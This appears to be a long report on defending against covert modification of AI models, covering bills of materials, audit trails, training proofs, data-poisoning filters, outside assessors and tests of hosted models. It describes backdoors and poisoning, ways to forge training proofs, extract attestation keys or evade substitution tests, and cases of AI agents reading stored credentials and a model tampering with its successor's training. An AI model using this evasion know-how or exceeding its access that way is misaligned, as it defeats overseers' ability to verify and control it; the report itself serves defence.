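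The record for a merge of ten models should list all ten parents with their hashes, along with the merging method and the proportions. The G7 list has no separate element for the method or the proportions. Each parent, which may itself be a merge, also needs its own record. If each parent independently had a 90% chance of having a complete record, the chance that all ten had one would be only about 35%.

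Good records are especially valuable for merges because they let someone else repeat the merge. Repeating it would expose a backdoor that the person doing the merge had added, but not one inherited from a parent model. Software that merges models already has the recipe, so it could write most of the record automatically.

A vendor filling in an AIBOM may know that a model's hash matches no published release, but not who altered the model. Friedman and Leiserson want vendors to record such cases explicitly. A customer can then refuse the model or ask for a comparison with the nearest official version.

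If an attacker secretly replaces a model's files but leaves the old AIBOM in place, a hash check will expose the swap. If the vendor creates the AIBOM after the swap, it will contain the altered model's hash and the check will pass. Chaudhuri and colleagues mention a demonstration in which researchers edited a popular model to spread misinformation and uploaded it under a legitimate-looking name. A tool that generated an AIBOM from that page would have recorded the impostor's own claims. The developer should therefore create the record during training or conversion, and later parties should add to it without replacing it.

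### Before and after a compromise

An unsigned AIBOM provides little protection before anyone knows of a problem, because whoever alters the model can also alter the record. A signed AIBOM is hardly better if nobody checks it. The G7 group acknowledges that an AIBOM is not enough by itself and must be connected to tools that look up known vulnerabilities, which for models means blocklists of compromised files.

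The same records become much more useful after a researcher finds a backdoor. If the backdoor is in version 1.2 of the hospital's model, the clinic can search its inventory for that version's hash and know within minutes whether it has the model. A hub can search for every model that lists the hash as a parent and warn the people who downloaded them. Investigators can test version 1.1 and the Granite parent. If both are clean, the change probably happened during the last round of fine-tuning, and the entry lists the dataset and the organization involved. Investigators would need the hospital's internal logs to find the individual responsible.

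The serious flaw discovered in Log4j, a common component of Java programs, shows why these records matter. Some products contained Log4j as many as twelve layers down, and many companies did not know they were using it. A backdoored model could be similarly hard to find after several rounds of fine-tuning, merging and quantization.

Few people could currently carry out such a search. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them in software. Only 27.9% of the publishers and 31.4% of the users had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. When they suspected a flaw in a parent model, both groups relied more on testing their own model's behavior than on tracing dependencies. Such testing is a reasonable way to look for a bias that appears in ordinary use, but it is poorly suited to finding a backdoor.

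The benefit also depends on how many models have records. CISA wants recipients of an SBOM to be able to conclude that they are safe from a flaw if the affected component is not listed. Nobody can draw that conclusion about a Hugging Face model today, because most declare no parent. Partial records can identify some affected models but can't show that the rest are safe.

### Trade secrets, paperwork and country of origin

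A detailed AIBOM could reveal which datasets a company bought, which competitor's model it started from, or which outdated software an attacker might exploit. US regulators faced this objection when they wrote a rule on foreign technology in connected cars. According to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), they dropped a plan to make companies file bills of materials and instead required them to keep documentation and provide it on request. A similar arrangement would suit the most sensitive fields in an AIBOM, but it would be a poor fit for hashes and parent models. Outsiders need those to warn one another quickly, and for an open-weight model they usually reveal little sensitive information.

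Small developers worry more about the work of keeping these records. In the survey by Ajibode and colleagues, 60% of publishers expected resistance to a mandatory SPDX profile for AI, compared with 34.7% of users. One publisher likened tracking every data source and library to "trying to count every grain of sand on a beach". No publisher named tools that generate AIBOMs as a promising improvement, and some users feared that such tools would fill in wrong information. The survey was small, and only 5% to 7% of those invited took part, so the exact percentages mean little, but the publishers who would have to do the paperwork clearly aren't asking for it.

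Most of this burden comes from documenting training data. A volunteer who quantizes a model could meet a much shorter requirement to record the hashes of the input and output files, the parent model, the type of change and the program used. The conversion software could fill in these details, and the volunteer could enter "unknown" for the parent model's training data. A government that wants records mainly to trace tampering should begin with this short list and demand more only from companies that sell AI systems for sensitive uses.

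Governments may also want AIBOMs to trace foreign involvement in AI systems. Friedman and Leiserson include country of origin among the possible dataset fields and suggest that some vendors should know their exposure to foreign ownership. They cite a US law under which government contractors must certify that they don't use chips from three Chinese companies. Morgan Lewis, a law firm, expects AIBOMs to serve as evidence of compliance with similar restrictions on AI.

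A country may have legitimate reasons to avoid a foreign supplier, but a country-of-origin field does not show whether a model has been tampered with. It would flag every unmodified copy of Qwen and miss a backdoor that a converter in a friendly country had added to an American model. Friedman and Leiserson also think the field is hard to fill in accurately, because developers often assemble datasets from many countries.

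Using AIBOMs to exclude countries could make tampering harder to trace. A company that would lose a government contract by naming a Chinese parent model has a strong reason to leave it out, and lineage is the information investigators need most after a compromise. A government that wants to exclude certain suppliers could instead ask for a separate certification, as the chip law does. Vendors selling to that government would still have a motive to hide a banned parent, but vendors selling to other customers could declare theirs without fear of losing business.

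## Audit trails for weight changes inside a developer

An audit trail records each change to a model's weights, including who made it, who approved it and when. If investigators trace a backdoor to a hospital's last round of fine-tuning, a bill of materials gives them the dataset and the organization, but they need an audit trail to identify the person who ran the job. Large developers need audit trails most because many people work on their models before anyone signs them, and a signature doesn't protect against an employee who changes the weights beforehand.

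### What each entry records

Suppose an engineer fine-tunes a developer's model to improve its answers to medical questions. The job starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, and produces a new checkpoint. Others can hold the engineer accountable for the change if the log contains the following:

| Field | Example | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Hash 5a10… | Find the entry that produced it |
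| Data version | medical-qa 7, hash e7b2… | Examine exactly the data the job used |
| Code version | Commit 8d21…, with settings and random seed | Run the job again |
| Resulting hash | 03fd… | Check whether a deployed model is this one |
| Requester | The engineer's account | Ask why the change was necessary |
| Approver | A colleague on another team | Ask what the colleague checked |
| Time | March 3, 2026, 14:05 | Compare it with login records |

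The entries form a chain, because each job starts from the result of an earlier one. If no entry lists the hash of a model on a production server, someone changed that model outside the recorded process. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank, Banerjee and Aarne are concerned that an attacker could do this by training a poisoned model separately and putting it in place of the real one. They recommend signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage of development.

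They worry less about direct edits to stored weights, which they expect to leave visible traces, such as a sudden rise in the model's error compared with earlier checkpoints. That seems right for crude edits, but Liu and Tsai changed a quantized model's answers with a few targeted edits that passed every statistical test. A developer should therefore also compare hashes.

A large training job can run for months, and a log with one entry per job does not record what happened during it. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fuller record that covers every training step, or adjustment of the weights. It could include the weights before and after each step, the data used, the settings and the random seeds. They warn that this would probably create major storage bottlenecks. One copy of a model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes, so saving it at each of 100,000 steps would take about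 14 petabytes.

A developer could instead save the weights every 1,000 steps, which takes 14 terabytes, and log only a 32-byte hash for each step. All the hashes together take 3.2 megabytes. They are useful only if someone can later repeat the steps exactly, which is difficult for large models.

### How a hash tree exposes later edits

An insider who tampers with a model has a reason to edit the log afterwards. A developer can make such edits detectable by storing the log as a hash tree.

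The logging software hashes every entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair. It repeats this until a single hash, the root, remains. With eight entries, A to H, the first round of pairing leaves four hashes, the next leaves two, and the last leaves the root. To prove that the log includes entry C, the developer gives an auditor C and three hashes: the hash of D, the joint hash of A and B, and the joint hash of E to H. The auditor hashes C, hashes the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

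Each time the log doubles in size, the proof that it includes a given entry grows by only one hash. In a log of 1,048,576 (2^20) entries, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 megabytes.

Suppose an auditor saved the root of this log last month, and someone now changes the approver's name in an old entry. This changes the entry's hash and the 20 hashes above it, including the root. The developer can no longer produce 20 hashes that link the altered entry to the saved root, because that would require finding two different inputs with the same hash. Adding entries also changes the root, but the developer can use about two dozen hashes to prove that the longer log still contains the old one unaltered. Web browsers already rely on public logs built this way to expose false website certificates.

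A hash tree reveals edits to the log only if someone outside the developer's control has saved its root. Otherwise, an administrator can edit an entry, rebuild the tree and replace the root. A dishonest developer could also show different logs to different auditors, so auditors need to compare their roots. A hash tree also can't detect an entry that was false when it was recorded.

### Insiders with permission to change the weights

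Banerjee and Aarne consider an insider attack moderately likely. Insiders know where the monitoring has gaps, though the threat of prosecution deters some of them. Banerjee and Aarne know of no court ruling on whether the main US computer-crime law covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

The same report warns that executives can override many security controls, and cites the frauds at Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as evidence of what can happen when powerful people are not accountable. Volkswagen's case resembles a backdoor because its cars recognized an emissions test and ran more cleanly during it. Junior engineers have less authority but work directly with the data and weights, and their actions attract less attention.

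The main control is two-person approval, under which the system carries out a change only after a second person authorizes it. Banerjee and Aarne want this for changes to datasets and data filters, and before a new model goes into production. They also want someone to verify independently that the deployed model matches the approved checkpoint. They want the log to record what testing was done and how the model should behave.

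Separation of duties supports an audit trail by dividing powers that would be dangerous together. For instance, the engineer who writes the training code should not administer the log. A lone insider who wants to change the weights covertly then has to recruit an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Deceiving a colleague may not be very hard, since nobody can review a model's 70 billion weights by hand. The approver can examine only the data, the code and the test results, and has to trust that the weights came from that data and code.

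An approver who reports to the requester offers little protection, especially if the requester is the chief executive. At least one approver for a release should be outside the requester's chain of command. Emergencies will sometimes justify an override, but the system should log it and automatically alert someone the chief executive cannot dismiss, such as an independent board member.

Copies of the log outside the company protect against insiders who control its servers. A developer can send the log's root hash, a short value computed from all its entries, to several outside parties every hour, because the hash reveals nothing about the model. Sending it hourly also limits how far anyone can backdate an entry. However, the developer cannot recover deleted entries from a root hash, so an outside custodian should also hold an encrypted copy of the whole log.

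AI agents with access to a developer's systems pose a similar threat. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a misaligned model could tamper with the training of its successor, although they thought the models of the time probably could not. According to the campaign site Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI's agents have since gained administrator access to some of the company's internal systems and read hundreds of stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realize that its models were behind the wider attack, which also hit Hugging Face. An agent with such access could alter a log kept only on those systems. It might also use one stolen account to request a change and another to approve it, unless approvers must confirm with a physical security key.

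### Proving that a training step happened as recorded

An insider who swaps in a poisoned model can add a log entry falsely stating that approved code and clean data produced it. Every hash in the entry will match a real file, so detecting the false entry requires evidence that the recorded inputs produced the recorded weights. Banerjee and Aarne note that integrity is much harder to verify during training than afterwards, because the weights keep changing and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

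With hardware attestation, a secure processor measures the training program before it starts and signs a statement linking the hashes of the program, the data and the resulting weights. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the statement without seeing the data. The protection can slow training considerably because the processors must encrypt what they send one another. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training steps on four protected graphics processors took 8 times as long on average and 41.6 times as long in the worst case. NVIDIA's newer chips encrypt these links in hardware, which should reduce the slowdown, but the largest models train on tens of thousands of processors, far more than the four in that test.

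Attestation also fails if someone extracts the signing keys from the hardware. In 2025, the TEE.fail attack extracted keys from current Intel and AMD servers using equipment that cost less than $1,000, which made it possible to forge attestations for NVIDIA's processors too. The attack requires physical access to the server, so it is a minor concern for a customer of a well-guarded data center but a serious one when the suspect is the company that owns the data center.

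Retained training transcripts need no special hardware. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) introduced a scheme in which the developer regularly saves checkpoints and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks some of these segments, repeats the training and checks that the result comes close to the next checkpoint. The match need not be exact, because different processors round numbers differently. The paper reports tests on image classifiers, which are tiny compared with today's language models, and argues that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training the model.

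That argument turned out to be wrong. In *Proof-of-Learning Is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2023), who included several of the scheme's inventors, forged transcripts with little computation. They concluded that nobody could design a provably secure version without a better theory of how neural networks learn. The forgeries exploit the tolerance for small differences, just as a dishonest converter can exploit a statistical test of a quantized copy.

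Repeating the training exactly would remove that tolerance. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) obtained identical results on three types of NVIDIA processor. Their method computes at higher precision than the model needs and stores some of the rounding decisions for the verifier. The largest model they tested was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

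Even when training can be repeated exactly, checking only a sample can miss an alteration, as it can with quantized files. If an insider altered one of a training run's 100 segments, repeating 10 of them has only a 10% chance of including it. Repeating all 100 takes as much compute as training the model again.

A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The developer publishes sealed values that fix the dataset and the weights, then proves that the stated training procedure produces those weights from that dataset. Outsiders can check the proof without seeing the dataset or the weights, and without trusting a chip manufacturer.

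However, the proof takes a long time to produce. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier with 10 million weights, trained on 16 images at a time. Each training step took about 15 minutes to prove, though checking the proof took a fraction of a second. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and a 70-billion-weight language model has 7,000 times as many weights. Errors in the cryptography can also undermine the guarantee. In 2018, developers of the digital currency Zcash found a flaw that would have let someone create counterfeit coins with valid proofs.

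For now, a large developer can realistically use attestation for short jobs such as fine-tuning, keep transcripts of its main training runs, and repeat suspicious segments after an incident. These measures would make it riskier to falsify an entry in the audit trail. They would not catch poisoned data that had been approved, because they confirm only that the developer trained on the recorded dataset.

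### Monitoring the training data

Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend protecting the data as carefully as the weights. Developers should keep datasets in write-once, read-many storage, hold copies in separate places, and regularly rehash the data to detect changes. They should also log every filter and transformation applied to the data. If someone later finds poisoned data, investigators can use these logs to work out which step introduced it or let it through.

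The log should include the address and collection time of each web page, and identify the model that wrote any AI-generated text. Researchers have found that a model can pick up another model's traits by training on harmless-looking text from it, if both derive from the same base model. An auditor who reads such text will find nothing wrong with it, and can only spot the risk from the record of where it came from. Banerjee and Aarne also want closer scrutiny of data from outside suppliers, but say that nobody has yet worked out how suppliers could credibly prove their data is sound.

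Filters that look for poisoned text have to be extremely accurate. The report gives the example of a hypothetical model with 5 trillion weights, trained on 100 trillion tokens, and assumes that 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each, or about 287,000 tokens, are enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter catches 99.9% of the poison, an attacker has to plant 1,000 times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training text. If the filter catches 99%, about 29 million tokens are enough.

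The experiment behind the 250-document figure covered models only up to 13 billion weights, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show an advantage for insiders. An outsider must get hundreds of millions of tokens onto the web, while an insider who can add data after filtering needs only the original 287,000. The log should therefore track data added after filtering with particular care.

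Disguised poisoned data is also hard to filter out. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, a language model used as the filter could not remove the poisoned examples even when given an exact description of how the attack worked. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this type of attack.

An insider could replace a filter with a less accurate version. To guard against this, the report proposes two-person approval for changes, tamper-proof logs, and occasional tests of whether the filters catch known malicious samples. It also suggests dividing the work so that no single team knows the whole filtering process. This makes it harder for an insider to craft data that gets through, but it could produce worse filters and would concentrate power in the few people who do know the whole process.

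### Gates between stages of development

These records can help stop an attack only if something checks them in time. A promotion gate is software that admits a model to the next stage, such as fine-tuning or deployment, only if its records pass the required checks. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes a gate that checks signed claims about how a model was made and how it can be used safely. The training claims cover the data, code, software environment, settings, hardware and the run itself. Each is tied to the hash of the resulting model, so nobody can reuse a clean model's claims for another file.

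The gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for a person to examine. In the paper's example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the model then tries to contact an outside server when the team loads it in an isolated environment, the gate can block it.

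This gate would stop an insider who swapped in a poisoned model from elsewhere, because the model's hash would have no training record and the model would be quarantined. If the insider had also signed a false record, the gate would let the model through unless it also required one of the proofs of training described above. A backdoor in approved data would get through either way, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot fully detect subtle backdoors. Their list of training claims also doesn't include the requester or the approver, so a developer worried about insiders would have to add them.

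The paper is a four-page proposal with no results yet. Its test plan includes measuring how long the gate delays a model, how often it wrongly stops a harmless one, and how often staff ask for exceptions. The last measure may matter most, because a gate that people routinely override will not stop an executive in a hurry. Evidence for related tools is also scarce. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of audit logs, provenance records, automatic release gates and similar mechanisms. Many described designs or prototypes, but fewer tested them under realistic conditions.

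### Who should read the logs

A developer's security team has to read the logs because only it can respond within minutes, but it works for the executives who may be behind a covert change. A regulator would have the power to demand records and punish false ones, though it would need specialists and secure facilities to interpret them. Outside assessors, whom two leading developers began admitting in late 2026, could also read the logs.

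According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now has "employee-like access". A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), gives some of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories, including information about model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

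These terms are much stronger than earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but did not use that right.

Auditors with deep access may still be unable to publish their evidence. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details might help its competitors move faster. Redaction should be less of a problem for an audit of weight changes, because METR could report that every change to a released model had two approvers, or that 14 changes did not, without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

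OpenAI's assessors have narrower access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for several of them. METR can examine checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Apollo Research gets selected checkpoints, relevant training data and records of "training interventions". The intervention records come closest to an audit trail of weight changes.

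Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports a warning from researchers at the safety group Nightingale that the limits could prevent a definitive finding.

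Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the six-week pilot does not give Transluce access comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and their outcomes. Transluce's unredacted findings go to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It would also be sensible to send that committee any report that implicated an executive, provided the committee was independent of that person.

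The questions announced for OpenAI's assessors concern the model's own conduct, such as deception or attempts to evade control, and how well OpenAI would notice it. They do not cover whether an insider has changed a model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader pledge that outside evaluators would help assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Logs of weight changes would fit that description, but neither this pledge nor the access to internal tools amounts to a systematic check of those logs.

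Gyges (2026) objects sharply to the same pledge in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff, and close social ties to the people it would be checking. The point about authority is hard to answer, because an assessor who depends on the company's permission can report a problem but cannot make the company fix it. Regular publication would at least make a withdrawal of access easy to notice. If METR confirmed every month that the log was intact, a month without a statement would prompt questions.

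Under a reasonable division of duties, the developer's staff would monitor the log continuously, at least two outside groups would hold the roots and inspect entries of their own choosing, and a regulator would have the right to demand entries after an incident. Outsiders should be able to read the log but should not have access to the systems that change weights, because that access would add to the number of insiders the developer has to guard against.

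### Secrecy, speed and staff privacy

A complete log would be valuable to a competitor or a spy because it would show which data mixtures the developer tried, which experiments failed and how the filters work. Hashes reduce this danger by letting assessors check that the chain is complete without opening the underlying files. They can then ask to see a small sample. The sample would still contain secrets, so the assessors would have to examine it on the developer's premises.

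Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures would significantly reduce productivity, which discourages companies from adopting them. If researchers started 1,000 experiments a week and a second person spent ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take about 167 hours, or the working week of four people. Most experiments never reach users, so a developer could log all of them automatically and require approval only when a checkpoint enters the sequence that leads to a released model. Text written by an experimental model can also end up in a released model's training data, so adding such text should require approval too.

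Employees may reasonably dislike a permanent record of their work, particularly if managers use it to compare their productivity. Since nobody can delete an entry without detection, the log should identify people by codes, and the developer should keep the list of names separately under its own retention rules. The log can also cover only changes to weights, data and training code.

Some assessors want much more access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Nightingale's founder, Sydney Von Arx, criticizing OpenAI for denying assessors access to its internal Slack messages. Messages could reveal problems that nobody logged, but reading them intrudes much more on staff, and an assessor doesn't need them to check who approved a weight change.

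### Open collaborative projects

These controls assume an employer that knows its staff and owns the computers. An open project may have contributors in a dozen countries, some of them pseudonymous, who train on borrowed machines. Casper and colleagues note that a single participant is more likely to introduce harmful behavior into models with such complex supply chains. Open projects therefore need an audit trail at least as much as other developers do, but a rule requiring identified employees, secure processors and resident assessors would exclude most of them.

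An open project can publish its data, code and log for anyone to read. Two maintainers from different organizations could sign off on each new version with their own keys, and a volunteer elsewhere could repeat a small fine-tuning job to check it. A developer working alone has no second approver, but could still let the training software record the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the resulting hash, and enter "none" under approver so that users know nobody else reviewed the change.

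## Checking which model a hosted service runs

A hospital that cannot afford the hardware for a large model may pay a provider to run one and send it questions over the internet. The hospital receives only text, not the model's files, so it cannot hash them or check their signature. The developer's audit trail doesn't solve this problem, because the hospital cannot see which logged checkpoint the provider is running.

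A provider may replace a model with a new version after telling customers (an announced update) or without telling them (an unannounced update). In a substitution, the provider charges for the advertised model but answers with a cheaper one, such as a smaller or heavily quantized model. The provider can also leave the weights unchanged and edit the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. As with a service's filters, secretly editing this prompt can change the answers as much as covert modification can, though it is not strictly covert modification.

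Some cases are hard to classify. In January 2026 the provider Together AI redirected the name of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. It listed the change in a public changelog, but a customer who didn't read it would have kept requesting the old name and received the other model's answers.

### How often hosted models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for over four months. Every hour they sent the letter "x" and recorded the log probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next token. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers counted only jumps far outside an endpoint's usual range as changes.

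The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 were in open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two said they could not share details. Some of the 37 may have been caused by new hardware or software rather than new weights, and nobody outside the providers can tell.

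Substitution seems much more common among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) tested 24 endpoints that resold access to well-known models, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 gave answers resembling those of cheaper Chinese models.

Providers can also change a service without knowing it. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before anyone identified them. At the peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to one model.

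### The unauthorized change to Grok's prompt

On May 14, 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa. Two days later, according to The Decoder (2025), xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the system prompt. xAI said the change, which directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violated its policies and values. The company did not name the person responsible.

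xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where, as IT-Online reported, the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists two more promises: extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a team to watch for problems around the clock. xAI had blamed an earlier incident, in February, on an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone.

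A log of weight changes would not have caught the May edit to xAI's prompt, because the edit left the weights and their hash unchanged. The log could only have helped xAI rule out retraining as the cause. To catch such an edit, a company needs the same audit trail and two-person approval for prompts as for weights. Its servers should also reject any prompt that lacks the second approval, because the person who made the May edit got around xAI's existing review process.

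Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the service uses the published text. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks, and xAI blamed a prompt that included a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The programmer Simon Willison could not find that line in the published history. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, he called xAI's manual publishing process inadequate and suggested updating the public copy automatically whenever the company deploys a new prompt. That would prevent accidental omissions, but a company that wanted to hide a prompt could still publish a different one.

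### A model that looked up its owner's opinions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* cites a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. When Willison (*Grok*, 2025) asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025) reports that it ran similar searches when asked about abortion and immigration, but not when asked about the best type of mango.

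These searches show that the owner's opinions could influence the model's political answers without users having been told, but not that anyone intended this. The system prompt told Grok 4 to look for sources representing all sides, and users could see the searches, which someone building a secret loyalty would probably have hidden. In another user's test, the model searched for Grok's own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it gave a long comparison of both sides.

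Willison thought the behavior was probably unintended. xAI said the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company. That is plausible, but a company that had trained the behavior deliberately could give the same explanation. Settling the question would require the training data and the record of who approved it. A secret loyalty is deliberate by definition, so this case has not been shown to be one.

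### Comparing a service's answers with a reference

A customer can test a hosted model by collecting its answers and comparing them with answers from a copy known to be genuine. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this with about 25 prompts and 10 answers per prompt from each source. They counted the positions at which two answers to the same prompt had the same token, and combined the averages:

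distance = (agreement within the reference answers) + (agreement within the service's answers) − 2 × (agreement between the two sets)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service also agree at 12, and a reference answer and a service answer agree at only 9. The distance between the two sets is then 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. It would be close to zero if both sets came from the same model. To find out how large a distance could arise by chance, the tester can repeatedly shuffle all the answers together, split them into two new sets, and recalculate the distance.

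The test detected a typical case of quantization or watermarking (hidden marks that identify AI-written text) 77.4% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published, and one differed by about as much as if the provider had swapped in GPT-3.5. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any optimization that could alter the answers.

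A dishonest provider can make the test much less effective by using the cheaper model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found that the test did no better than chance when 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy. It also usually missed quantized versions of smaller models, even when they supplied every answer. A provider might also recognize test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

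*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents a test for partial substitution. The tester asks the service for random numbers or strings, because models are bad at producing them and each model is biased in a different way. Suppose the provider uses a substitute for 10% of requests, and half of the substitute's answers contain a pattern that the genuine model never produces. Each question then has a 5% chance of exposing the substitute, so the tester needs 59 questions for a 95% chance of detection. If the provider uses the substitute half as often, the tester needs about twice as many questions.

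When the genuine model sometimes produces the same patterns as the substitute, halving the substitution rate can quadruple the number of questions needed. In tests that mixed real answers from 17 models, 80 questions detected a 30% substitution 85% of the time, with false alarms in 1.7% of cases. This detection rate covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of models, because the researchers excluded the other 54 as too hard to tell apart. Many of the excluded pairs were close relatives, and a relative of the advertised model is a natural choice for a provider that wants to save money discreetly.

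Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, an auditor who tested 100 honest endpoints every day would get about 620 false alarms a year. Honest providers also differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues compared providers of the same open-weight model and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to quantization and differences in software. A positive result is therefore a reason to question the provider but does not prove fraud. A negative result isn't conclusive either, since a provider can train a weaker model to imitate the advertised one in such tests.

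Tests that use more information can be far more precise. A model normally picks each token partly at random. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the provider and the tester use the same random seed, so the tester can expect almost the same answer from a trusted copy. Over 98% of the tokens matched when the provider was honest, and the test detected a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For an open-weight model, a tester can do this without an agreed seed by asking the service always to choose the most likely token.

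Repeating the process requires the weights, which the customer of a closed model does not have. That customer can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for prompts where a model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. A tiny change to the weights can make one of those words stop appearing. Over 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints, including the Mistral model that Together AI had redirected. Such monitoring cannot reveal problems that existed before it began, and like other behavioral tests it would probably miss a backdoor whose trigger nobody has tried.

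### Attested serving

Hardware attestation works for serving a model as well as for training one. The secure processor signs a statement containing the hashes of the serving program and the weights, and the hospital compares the weights' hash with the one in the developer's signed release. The statement must be tied to the hospital's connection, or the provider could show everyone a statement from a server running the unmodified model and send their questions to a different server.

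Cai and colleagues measured the cost for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a single NVIDIA H100 processor.

| Measure | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, 64 requests at once | 971 | 943 | 3% |
| Tokens per second, one request | 117 | 99 | 15% |
| Wait for the first token, 64 requests at once | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% |
| Wait for the first token, one request | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% |

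The first row matters most to a busy provider, and 3% is a small overhead. But the largest models need many processors, and encrypting the traffic between processors severely slowed protected training in the tests described earlier. Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid the need for special hardware, but Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-weight model, after 23 days of preparation.

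The provider has physical access to the servers, so key extraction is as serious a concern here as in training. The hospital also needs to know that the measured program does what the provider claims, so outsiders must be able to read its code. If the measurement covers the weights but not the system prompt, an edit like the one to Grok's system prompt would go unnoticed.

### Version names, notices and old versions

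Attestation will take years to spread, and most customers would benefit sooner from simpler duties.

| Option | What the hospital gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version names | One name always means the same model | The provider changes the model and keeps the name |
| Change notices | A date on which to repeat its own tests | The provider hides a change or fails to notice it |
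| Published prompts | The instructions behind a strange answer | The published text is not the one in use |
| Retained old versions | Time to test the new version, and a way back | Known flaws stay in use |
| Third-party attestation | Evidence from someone other than the provider | The third party is wrong or compromised |

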